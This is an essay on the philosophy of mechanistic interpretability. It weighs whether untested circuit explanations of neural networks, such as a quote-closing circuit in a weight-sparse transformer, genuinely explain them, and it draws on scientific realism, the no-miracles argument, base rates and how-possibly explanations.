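# Whether unconfirmed mechanistic explanations of neural networks can genuinely explain them

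## What is being explained, and what counts as confirmed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks work inside. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training by correcting the network's errors on example data. Nobody writes down the rules by which the trained network turns an input into an output, so researchers who want those rules have to propose them afterwards as mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation is an account of some behaviour that names internal parts, what each part does, and how together they produce the output. Most of the explanations proposed so far have passed some tests, but not enough to rule out the alternatives. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such an account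 already explains the network or merely predicts it, and about what further evidence would settle the matter.

### Exact numbers, posited parts

Anyone who holds a network's files can read every weight, compute every activation (the value that an internal unit takes on a given input), repeat an experiment exactly and overwrite any value. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist being able to see and move every particle, and observe that this access has not produced understanding. The variables that would make the computation intelligible are generally not single units or weights, so researchers have to posit them. They call such a variable a feature, meaning a property of the input that they hypothesize the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations.

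Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Someone can have the whole program and still not know what its variables stand for.

Single neurons and attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, are obvious but poor candidates for the parts of a mechanistic explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that both respond to several unrelated things. A researcher must therefore decide how to divide the network before describing what each part does and testing the description, and a mistake in the division undermines the later steps. Biologists also face this problem. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza,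 2024) sets out the standard philosophical account, in which a mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, and scientists often infer the parts from what the system does without ever observing them. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook) correspondingly defines a system as opaque to people who lack knowledge of the elements that matter for their purposes, so a person can know every weight of a network and still find it opaque.

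In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr introduced the vocabulary usually used to describe this gap. His computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical medium carries out those steps. For a network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matrix multiplications at the implementation level, where we know essentially everything. We know less about the algorithm, which Zednik (2019) describes formally in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. If the behaviour is a function *f* from input to output, the algorithm consists of the intermediate states *s*₁, *s*₂, … *sₙ* and the transitions between them that lead from input to output.

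An informative algorithm has to group many activations into a few meaningful states, and the network's arithmetic does not dictate the grouping. Treating each layer's activations as the states and the arithmetic between layers as the transitions leaves out what the activations represent, so *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls it a trivial use of Marr's scheme. Marr's levels are also harder to separate in neural networks than in his own examples. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and a claim such as "this neuron detects quotation marks" belongs to both levels.

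### A circuit that closes quotation marks

For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero (in the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand was nonzero). Each neuron therefore connected to few others, which made its role easier to trace. One test task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double.

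For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the job to a fixed standard. A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that carries out one behaviour. The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between them).

The circuit works in two steps. At the opening mark, an early layer computes two values. Gao and colleagues call one the "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of mark, and the other the "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head retrieves this information. An attention head gives each earlier position *j* a weight *aⱼ* that grows with the product of a query *q*, computed at the current position, and a key *kⱼ*, computed at position *j*. The weights sum to one, and the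 head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ *aⱼvⱼ*. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query is a positive constant. The opening mark therefore gets most of the weight, and the output takes the sign of the classifier at that mark, which determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero or, as here, by freezing it at its average over the training data. When they froze everything outside the circuits, the remaining nodes still did the tasks. When they instead froze only the circuits, performance collapsed. The first result shows behavioural faithfulness, which means that the circuit run alone gives the same outputs as the network on this task. It does not establish explanatory faithfulness, which requires the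 steps inside to match as well.

They also checked their labels for the nodes by patching, which replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. In a related experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary dense one, with linear maps to translate between the two. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and pushed its activations in the direction that corresponded to "single" in the sparse model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

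*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study, describes two neurons from the same string-closing circuit, one that fires on double quotation marks and one that fires on single ones. If both studies describe the same trained model, their labels need not conflict. If *d* is the first neuron's activation and *s* is the second's, then *d* + *s* is positive for any quotation mark, and the sign of *d* − *s* distinguishes double from single. Addition and subtraction therefore turn one pair of labels into the other. The underlying numbers are identical, so a researcher could list the intermediate states using either pair.

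### Grades of support

These tests differ in how much they establish. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

At the lowest level, an explanation fits the activations that researchers have observed. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. Suppose a pattern of activations in one layer predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that causes both the pattern and the refusal.

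An explanation has stronger support if it correctly predicts the effect of interventions, for example that changing certain activations will make the model refuse more or less often. Joshi and colleagues accept such a result as proof that intervening on those activations changes refusal under the conditions tested, but they deny that it identifies *the* refusal mechanism or shows that the effect will extend to new attempts to trick the model. Pearl's top rung concerns a single case, such as whether a particular prompt would have drawn a refusal if a given activation had been different. The answer for one prompt does not carry over to other prompts either.

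A successful intervention can leave the mechanism undetermined, because a patch can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites work in which patching changed the output through a dormant parallel pathway rather than the part of the network credited with the effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, generalise the point: "Validation is not identification." A patching result supports a claim about a circuit only on the assumptions that the circuit includes all the causal routes, that the patch activates no dormant ones, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. Lin and Liu examined ten hand-picked papers, and none had a section setting out such assumptions. For a larger set of thirty, their coders worked from titles and abstracts,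 which cannot show what the main text contains. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common the omission is, but the logical point does not depend on them.

An explanation is less likely to predict new cases correctly by accident. Gao and colleagues give an example from another circuit, which decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. As they reconstruct it, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, treats the average as the depth of nesting, and writes two brackets if the average passes a threshold. An average is a poor way to count, so the explanation implies that the model will make two mistakes. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model treat a flat list as nested. A very long nested list should dilute the average, roughly in proportion to one over the length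 of the text, and make the model treat the list as flat. Both mistakes occurred, and the second occurred even in the full model with nothing removed.

That is impressive, but it is stronger evidence for some parts of the explanation than for others. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, and nobody had traced a circuit in those. Any mechanism that averages over the context would be expected to fail this way. The evidence for this particular set of channels comes mainly from the finding that the failures tracked the strength of the one channel that the explanation identifies with depth.

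The most demanding test of an explanation is to name a rival and find a result that the two predict differently. For pruned circuits, a natural rival is that the search procedure creates the circuit by deleting parts until whatever remains happens to give the right answer. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this on his own replication. He invented a nonsense task in which the "correct" word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing the right pronoun took about 10 nodes. He also found nodes that played different roles in the pruned circuit and the original model.

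His most telling experiment used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. In the pruning prompts, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed either by tracking the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. He ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 runs that reached the target. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex, whereas the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts. Those circuits had matched the network on the pruning task while using a different method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar error in a toy model whose workings were known in advance. A popular tracing tool rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single steps, and the outputs still matched.

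None of this refutes the quote-closing circuit. Drori used English sentences, and he set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average. He concedes that using zero may have made his circuits less faithful. But no one in these studies has run the same test on the quote-closing circuit. Gao and colleagues say they are confident of the mechanism on their task, but also that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

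An unconfirmed explanation fits the evidence so far, but nobody has run the tests that would rule out its serious rivals. It may be low on the scale, like a label that matches some activations, or quite high, like the quote-closing circuit. No experiment rules out every conceivable alternative, so confirmation has to be relative to a claim. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, evidence picks out a class of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. If a claim holds under every explanation in the class, it is safe even though the tests cannot show which explanation is right. For example, the claim that the model records the type of the opening mark early and copies it to the end holds under both ways of labelling the quote neurons, but the claim that the model has a unit for quotation marks in general may not.

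### Truth, justification and understanding

People in this debate often mix up three questions about an explanation: whether it is true of the network, whether anyone is justified in believing it, and whether it gives understanding. The answers can differ. A programmer who guesses, before any experiment, that the model copies the type of the opening mark may well be right but doesn't have much reason to be sure. Someone who had seen only Drori's opposite-sex prompts would have had decent evidence for a false account. The grades of support bear directly on whether belief in an explanation is justified, and only through that on whether the explanation is true.

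Understanding is the least settled of the three. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, understanding a phenomenon means grasping an accurate explanation of it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some practical goal. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: functional understanding, which covers what a thing is supposed to do but not how; explanatory understanding; and objectual understanding, a grasp of how the items in some domain are related. On the accounts it draws on, a person can have some objectual understanding without having an actual explanation, and it is doubtful that understanding why something happens always requires strict truth, because scientists rely on idealisations. If that is right, an account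 of a merely possible mechanism (a how-possibly explanation) could improve our understanding before we know whether it is true. Anyone who holds that understanding requires truth will reject this inference, and further experiments on the network will not change their minds.

Explaining a network differs from using a network to explain the world. A biologist might hope to learn about proteins by studying a model that predicts their shapes better than any theory. For that, the model must be right about proteins, and the explanation must be right about the model. An explanation of the network itself only has to be right about the network, so it can be just as good when the network is wrong. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Researchers traced the mistake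 to neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This discovery let them explain and predict the model's errors, even though it taught them nothing about apples or phones.

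## The realist view: an explanation explains if it is true

For a realist, an account of a network explains the network's behaviour if it is at least approximately true, however well anyone has tested it. An unconfirmed explanation may therefore already explain the behaviour, although nobody yet knows that it does. For example, in 1628 the physician William Harvey argued that blood circulates, and he had to suppose that it passes from the arteries to the veins through channels too small to see. Marcello Malpighi saw those channels, the capillaries, under a microscope in 1661. A realist would say that Harvey's account already explained the circulation of the blood before then, and that Malpighi's observation gave people a better reason to believe it.

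Realists require truth because a false account gives the wrong cause for a behaviour even when its predictions are correct. Someone who mistook one of Drori's misleading pronoun circuits for the network's own method would have correctly predicted the network's output on the opposite-sex sentences. On the realist view, they would still not have explained that output, because the network was doing something else.

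Many interpretability researchers work as if realism were correct. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three assumptions they commonly make: that activations encode the variables of an internal computation, that successive layers combine these features in structured circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms which people can at least partly describe. These are claims about what is in the network, whether or not anyone finds it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that scientific explanation aims at truth, and that a property such as simplicity counts in an explanation's favour only if it is a reliable sign of truth. They also require a mechanistic explanation to be "ontic", meaning that the things it mentions are real. Their companion paper illustrates this requirement with a pen that falls off a desk. Suppose someone claims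 that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This account gives a complete chain of causes, but if there is no aether, it does not explain the fall.

### The explanation inside the network

An explanation can be true only if there is something for it to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks have a structure for explanations to describe, a position they call the Explanatory View. They start from generalisation, which is success on inputs that were not in the training data. A network generalises by exploiting regularities in its data, and regularities allow a shorter description. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can replace thousands of readings of an ideal pendulum's position over an hour. A network that generalises has likewise acquired some internal structure more compact than a list of answers, and this structure is the reason for its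 outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised description of this structure the *ur-explanation*. It consists of the computations that the network performs over its learned representations. It need not be elegant, since a network may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

The rival view treats a network as an oracle whose predictions we trust because of its track record. On this view, there is nothing inside the network for an explanation to match, so calling a circuit faithful can only be a claim about the statistics of its outputs.

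Because the ur-explanation refers to representations, the view needs a test for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and patching in activations from another input must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The "quote type classifier" in the quote-closing circuit would meet these conditions if its sign varied with the type of the opening mark, if freezing it impaired the choice of closing mark, and if inserting its value from a single-quoted string made the model close a double-quoted string with a single mark.

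Explanatory faithfulness can then be defined layer by layer. For an input *x*, let *sᵢ*(*x*) be the intermediate state that the explanation gives for layer *i*, and let *hᵢ*(*x*) be the network's activations at that layer. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that *sᵢ*(*x*) matches *hᵢ*(*x*) at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness compares only the final outputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. According to one explanation, it computes *a* + *b* first, and according to another, it computes *b* + *c* first. On the input 2, 3, 4, both give 9, but the intermediate value is 5 under the first explanation and 7 under the second. A researcher can tell the explanations apart by reading the middle layer, but not by testing the outputs.

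Real cases are harder because the explanation's state may be "double quotation mark", while the network's state is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. Comparing them requires a rule for translating one into the other, and the definition does not specify that rule. If the rule is very flexible, it can produce a match that depends little on what the network does.

### A perfect score for the raw arithmetic

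The definition also implies that the best possible explanation is a list of every activation the network computes, since the list matches the network exactly, with *sᵢ* = *hᵢ* at every layer. But this list only repeats the network's own arithmetic, which researchers had from the start and did not find helpful for understanding the network.

The explanation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "straightforward" is a full trace of the network's calculation for a given input, which amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the resulting output. They argue that such a trace is typically a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating, and that a good explanation is compact and uses the concepts the network has learned.

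That is a sensible reply, but it means that faithfulness cannot be the whole standard. A realist can accept this and hold that truth is necessary for explaining, while something else picks out the useful truths. For example, a complete list of the positions and velocities of the molecules in a gas is true, but it doesn't tell most people why the gas expands when heated.

A drawback of this reply is that any explanation shorter than the full trace has to leave something out, so it will usually match the activations less closely. The label "double quotation mark", for example, replaces a precise number. How much loss is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that how to measure precision is also a choice. A guarantee about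 a safety-critical system needs a closer match than a rough attempt to steer one. The realist can accept that the translation rule, the measure and the tolerance depend on the purposes of the person asking, because once they are fixed, whether an explanation meets them is a fact about the network.

### Is the ur-explanation unique?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a network has only one ur-explanation, and they cite an appendix for the argument in a footnote. In the appendix, they argue that successful networks contain real representations and that successful explanations of networks are probably faithful. They mention uniqueness there in only one sentence, in the conclusions, where they assert it without argument. Their earlier arguments don't support it either, because the success of one explanation is no evidence that a different explanation would fail.

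The fact that a network is deterministic does not guarantee a single ur-explanation. Each input produces exactly one sequence of activations, or trace, but the ur-explanation is supposed to be an idealised description of the trace, and one trace can have several such descriptions. For example, the two labellings of the quotation-mark neurons are interchangeable, and nothing in the arithmetic makes one of them the original. Choosing the shortest description does not help in this case because the two are about equally long, and in general a description's length depends on the language it is written in.

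A weaker claim, which counts descriptions that translate exactly into each other as one explanation, is easier to defend. Under this claim, the two accounts of the quotation marks no longer compete. But the good explanations of a network may not all be related in this way. Two published accounts of small networks that combine group elements appeared to contradict each other, which suggests that this needs checking case by case.

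A realist can accept more than one explanation of the same network. A coarse account and a detailed one can both be true, just as a street map and a satellite photograph can both be accurate. It would be a problem if two incompatible accounts fitted everything that anyone could measure, because a realist would then have to say that at least one is false without any way of finding out which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) holds that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

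### The argument from success

Realists use the no-miracles argument to justify believing that an explanation correctly describes the inside of a network when the evidence consists of successful predictions. Hilary Putnam made the argument famous in *Mathematics, Matter and Method* (1975). Our best scientific theories correctly predict things that nobody had observed when scientists devised the theories. This success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Realists prefer an account without miracles, so they conclude that we should believe the theories are approximately true and the unobserved things they mention, such as electrons, exist. New predictions matter because anyone can adjust a false theory to fit known results. Constructive empiricists, who accept theories but believe only what they imply about observable things, do not infer truth from success.

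Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument twice. One use treats the network as a theory of the world and argues that, since it predicts new data so well, its representations probably correspond to real things. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) defend an argument of this kind for systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They conclude that if the no-miracles argument is sound for science, a version for AI is sound as well. A proponent of the AI version later expressed two doubts about it in a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, and proposed a new version based on a concept called "quasi-representation". *Explaining AI's successes* is also about this concept.

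Even a sound argument about the network's relation to the world would leave open which explanation of the network is correct. To address this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to the researcher's explanation, treating it as a theory of the network. Suppose the explanation very successfully predicts the relevant information in the activations at each layer, and the activations behave as representations when someone intervenes on them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such explanations routinely failed to correspond to the ur-explanation, so we have reason to think that this one roughly does.

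Realists point to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) as a practical case. The paper introduces statistical tests of how far a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits that programmers had written into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

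These tests are useful, but they don't establish what the argument assumes. A circuit can preserve behaviour, be where the behaviour is concentrated and contain no unnecessary parts while its intermediate states still represent something other than what the researcher supposes. None of the three criteria requires comparing the explanation with the network layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that passing the tests at an appropriate significance level gives reason to believe in explanatory faithfulness, but concede in a footnote that the levels used in practice may be much too weak. As an example of an explanation that does match layer by layer, they give Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of a small network trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). They note that other explanations do worse, and that substituting the explanation for part of the network's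 computation noticeably changes the network's performance.

### Successful theories that were false

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed about a dozen theories that were successful in their day although, by the realist's own standards, their central terms referred to nothing. His examples include phlogiston, the supposed substance that burning releases, caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, and the ether, the supposed medium of light waves. The ether is the most troublesome for realists because Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which he understood as a theory of vibrations in such a medium, correctly implied that the shadow of a small disc would have a bright spot at its centre, which nobody had expected. A theory can therefore pass the kind of test that the no-miracles argument relies on and still be wrong about what exists.

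Interpretability already has similar cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite explanations that looked plausible but turned out to be incomplete, or even confabulations that corresponded to nothing inside the model. The field is too young for its record to support a strong induction, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful explanation need not be true, and Drori's circuits already provide several.

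In *Scientific Realism* (1999), Stathis Psillos replied to Laudan that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory needed to derive it. Pierre-Simon Laplace, for example, used the caloric theory, which treats heat as a fluid, to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was too low. His derivation needed the assumption that a sound wave heats the air it compresses too quickly for the heat to escape, but it did not need heat to be a fluid. So the success supported an idea that physicists still hold, and did not support the existence of caloric. Critics of this selective realism complain that it is easy to identify the parts a prediction needed once we know which parts survived, and much harder beforehand.

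For circuits, a researcher can often tell beforehand which claims a prediction depends on, by removing a claim from the explanation and checking whether the prediction still follows. In the bracket-counting circuit, for example, the model's failure on very long lists follows from the averaging, whichever channels do it. A selective realist should therefore believe in the averaging because of that failure, but wait for separate evidence about which channels are involved. The same reasoning applies to the label on a feature. If increasing a direction in the activations consistently makes refusals more likely, that supports a claim about the direction's effect. It doesn't support the further claim that the direction encodes the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful, because the prediction doesn't depend on that claim.

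This method shows which of an explanation's claims are needed to derive a prediction. But another explanation might yield the same prediction from different claims, so the selective realist still has to look for rivals.

In *Structural Realism* (1989), John Worrall pointed out that Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through survived the change to James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, although physicists later abandoned the ether. Fresnel was right about how certain quantities depend on one another even though he was wrong about what light is. Worrall concluded that a theory's success supports its structure, meaning the relations its equations express, but gives little evidence about the nature of the things related.

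This view fits the quotation-mark neurons fairly well. The two labellings disagree about what the basic features are, but they agree on how the input determines the pair of values and how the pair determines the output, and a structural realist believes the part they agree on. Joshi and colleagues reach a similar position from statistics. They argue that a proof that data can identify something is a statement about which structure is recoverable, "not about what entities exist". Their example is the sparse shift autoencoder, a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. If its assumptions hold, it recovers those concepts, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them, and a researcher who labelled one of its outputs "sentiment" would be claiming more than the method can show.

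A structural realist about circuits believes in the pattern of dependence (this value is high when that one is, and the output follows) but is cautious about the names researchers give the nodes. However, the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that it is almost trivial to claim only that some things stand in a certain pattern of relations, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit. The analogous mistake for networks would be to count any correspondence between an algorithm and the activations, however contrived. To avoid it, the structural realist has to restrict the relations to causal ones, which researchers can check by changing one value and observing the others.

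### Features as tools

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to theories and too little to laboratories. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described an experiment in which physicists looked for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They changed the charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded, "if you can spray them then they are real." The physicists relied on the effects of electrons to study something else and were no longer testing whether electrons exist. They could keep using electrons this way while their theories of the electron changed.

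Interpretability seems to offer plenty of this kind of evidence. Researchers add a direction to a model's activations, and its answers change as intended. For example, Gao and colleagues steered a dense model towards closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. On a quick reading of Hacking, such features are real because we can use them to change the model's behaviour.

The comparison breaks down because a sceptic doubts that the network uses the direction for the purpose its label suggests, not that the direction exists. The direction is a list of numbers, and it exists just as any other list of the same length does. Changing the output by pushing along it does not settle the doubt, because a large enough push in many directions will change the output somehow. Joshi and colleagues also report that a direction may be an excellent guide to whether a concept is present, even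 when pushing along it fails to change the behaviour reliably.

Hacking's criterion requires more than showing that an entity has an effect. The physicists knew the properties of electrons well enough to use them as instruments for investigating something else. A feature would meet the same standard if researchers could take a direction whose effects they had established on some inputs, use it to discover an unrelated fact, such as which later components read the information, and then confirm that fact by other means. This support is easier to get for features than for circuits, because a researcher can add, remove or transfer a direction as a unit. A claim about a circuit covers many parts and the connections between them, and successfully manipulating one part gives little evidence about the rest. So entity realism might justify belief in a feature while leaving the circuit around it undecided.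 This largely fits Hacking's intent, since he was a realist about entities but not about theories.

### How much a passed test is worth

All these arguments assume that a false explanation would be unlikely to succeed. Colin Howson objected in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that even if we grant this, the simplest form of the no-miracles argument draws the wrong conclusion because it ignores how common true theories were among the candidates to begin with. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. In medicine, for example, most positive results on a fairly accurate test for a rare disease come from healthy patients.

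Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that an explanation is right. Let *t* be the probability that a right explanation passes, and *f* the probability that a wrong one passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an explanation is right, given that it has passed, is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

An invented example shows how much depends on *f*. Of 1,000 candidate explanations, 100 are right, so *p* = 0.1, and right explanations pass 95% of the time.

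| Invented case | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Probability that a passing explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations pass 30% of the time | 95 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 95/365, about 0.26 |
| Wrong explanations pass 2% of the time | 95 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 95/113, about 0.84 |

Right explanations nearly always pass in both cases, so a researcher who knew only this could not tell the cases apart. An explanation that passes the lenient test is still probably wrong, with a 0.26 probability of being right. Passing a second test with the same error rates would raise that probability to about 0.53, but only if the tests were independent. Two kinds of ablation on the same prompts are unlikely to be independent, because whatever helps a wrong circuit pass one will often help it pass the other.

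Realists have an answer to Howson. In *The no miracles argument without the base rate fallacy*, Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann base the argument on how often theories in a whole field succeed, rather than on a single theory's success. If *r* is the share of all candidates that pass, then *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of all candidates pass the lenient test. Then *p* is 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46, and a passing explanation is right with probability 0.73. But calculating *r* requires counting the failures too, and researchers seldom publish explanations that did not work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dawid and Hartmann's version for the general argument, but they give no values for *p* or *f* when they apply it to explanations of networks.

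In most of science, nobody can measure *f*, the rate at which false explanations pass a test. We cannot observe universes in which general relativity is false to see how often it would still predict eclipses correctly. Researchers can come close to measuring *f* for neural networks. They can run the same method on a network with random weights, where any learned mechanism it reports is a false find. They can also build a network with a known mechanism and test deliberately wrong explanations of it. The hand-written circuits that Shi and colleagues tested similarly give some idea of *t*, the rate at which true explanations pass. Researchers can therefore largely settle whether a false explanation of a network would need a miracle to succeed by counting how often false explanations pass.

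The count of wrong explanations that pass has to include near misses, such as a circuit that tracks the second name where the network tracks the first. These are the dangerous errors in a trained network, and they will probably pass more often than explanations of a random network, which are wrong in an obvious way. A rate from random networks alone may therefore be too low. The researcher must also test the whole search procedure, because a program that examines thousands of possible circuits and reports the best one has far more chances to succeed by luck than a single circuit chosen in advance. To be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is below 2%, a researcher would need about 150 independent trials with wrong explanations and no passes. After 20 trials without a pass, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, and with the invented prior of 0.1, a passing explanation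 would be right only about 43% of the time.

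## The view that a possible mechanism already explains something

On the realist view, an untested account of a network may or may not explain its behaviour, and nobody yet knows which. Some philosophers think the account has some value either way, provided it describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour. They call such an account a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which describes the mechanism that does produce the behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation counts as an explanation and, if so, what it explains.

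### From potential explanations to possible ones

In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are laws and starting conditions and whose conclusion is the event to be explained. An argument of this form is a potential explanation, even if its premises are false. Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, objects that this standard is too weak. In Rudyard Kipling's children's story, the camel gets its hump by saying "Humph!" too often. If we add the premise that animals who say "Humph!" grow humps, the hump follows logically, but we have learned nothing about how camels could have gotten their humps.

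William Dray was interested in how people explain things that seem impossible. In his 1957 example, radio listeners hear that a baseball fielder caught a ball twenty feet above the ground, and they can't understand how. Learning that he climbed a ladder removes their reason for thinking he couldn't have caught it. It doesn't explain why he did catch it, since he could have climbed the ladder and missed.

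*How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) treats how-possibly explanations as claims about possibility. A how-actually explanation has the form "*p* because *q*", where *p* is the thing to be explained and *q* is what explains it. A how-possibly explanation has the form "possibly (*p* because *q*)". The possibility claim can be true when *q* is false, as long as *q* could have been true. So someone can have excellent evidence for "possibly (*p* because *q*)" and none for "*p* because *q*".

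The kind of possibility also matters. A young-earth creationist's flood is a logically possible cause of the Grand Canyon, but not a causally possible one, so it gives no causal how-possibly explanation. Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, adds that showing that something is possible achieves less than explaining how it is possible.

### Describing, sketching and explaining

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver distinguished how-possibly, how-plausibly and how-actually descriptions of mechanisms in 2000. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver uses the distinction to work out when a model explains. He begins with models that only describe, such as Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted where the planets would appear but doesn't explain why they move. A model of a mechanism must match inputs to outputs and also have parts that correspond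 to parts of the real system.

Craver then grades models of mechanisms on two scales. Completeness runs from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description, which would be too long for anyone to use. Evidential support runs from how-possibly through how-plausibly to how-actually. The two are easy to confuse, but a sketch that leaves out most of the mechanism may be right about everything it includes, and a how-possibly model may specify every detail and be wrong about all of them. Many accounts of circuits in language models are both incomplete and poorly tested.

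Craver's main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Part of it gives the sodium current across a nerve cell's membrane as

*G m*³*h* (*V* − *V*ₙₐ),

where *G* is the greatest possible conductance, *V* − *V*ₙₐ is the electrical driving force, and *m* and *h* vary between 0 and 1. Hodgkin and Huxley had a mechanism in mind. Three particles in the membrane must each move into position, each with probability *m*, and a fourth must not be blocking the way, which has probability *h*. If *m* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.5, the membrane conducts sodium at 0.8³ × 0.5, or about 26%, of its maximum.

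Hodgkin and Huxley's equations fitted the data very well, and their work won a Nobel Prize. But they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They could have fitted the same curves with one variable instead of two, and a different equation would have suggested different particles or none.

For years afterwards, biophysicists treated the word "channel" as a placeholder. At meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists asked anyone who used it to state first that it implied nothing about a mechanism. Channels gained acceptance when researchers isolated them, sequenced their proteins, blocked them with drugs and recorded from them one at a time.

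Craver concludes that how-possibly models are useful for exploring what might be going on but "are not adequate explanations". But he thinks a sketch can be a partial explanation. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley already knew that ions cross the membrane when its permeability changes, and Craver counts this as a partial explanation because it describes real parts and activities rather than merely possible ones.

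He also warns about filler terms, words that stand for an activity without specifying it. His examples include "encode", "process" and "represent", which interpretability researchers use constantly. Saying that a neuron "encodes" the type of a quotation mark is harmless if someone can explain how later parts of the network read the value, but otherwise the word may hide a gap in the explanation.

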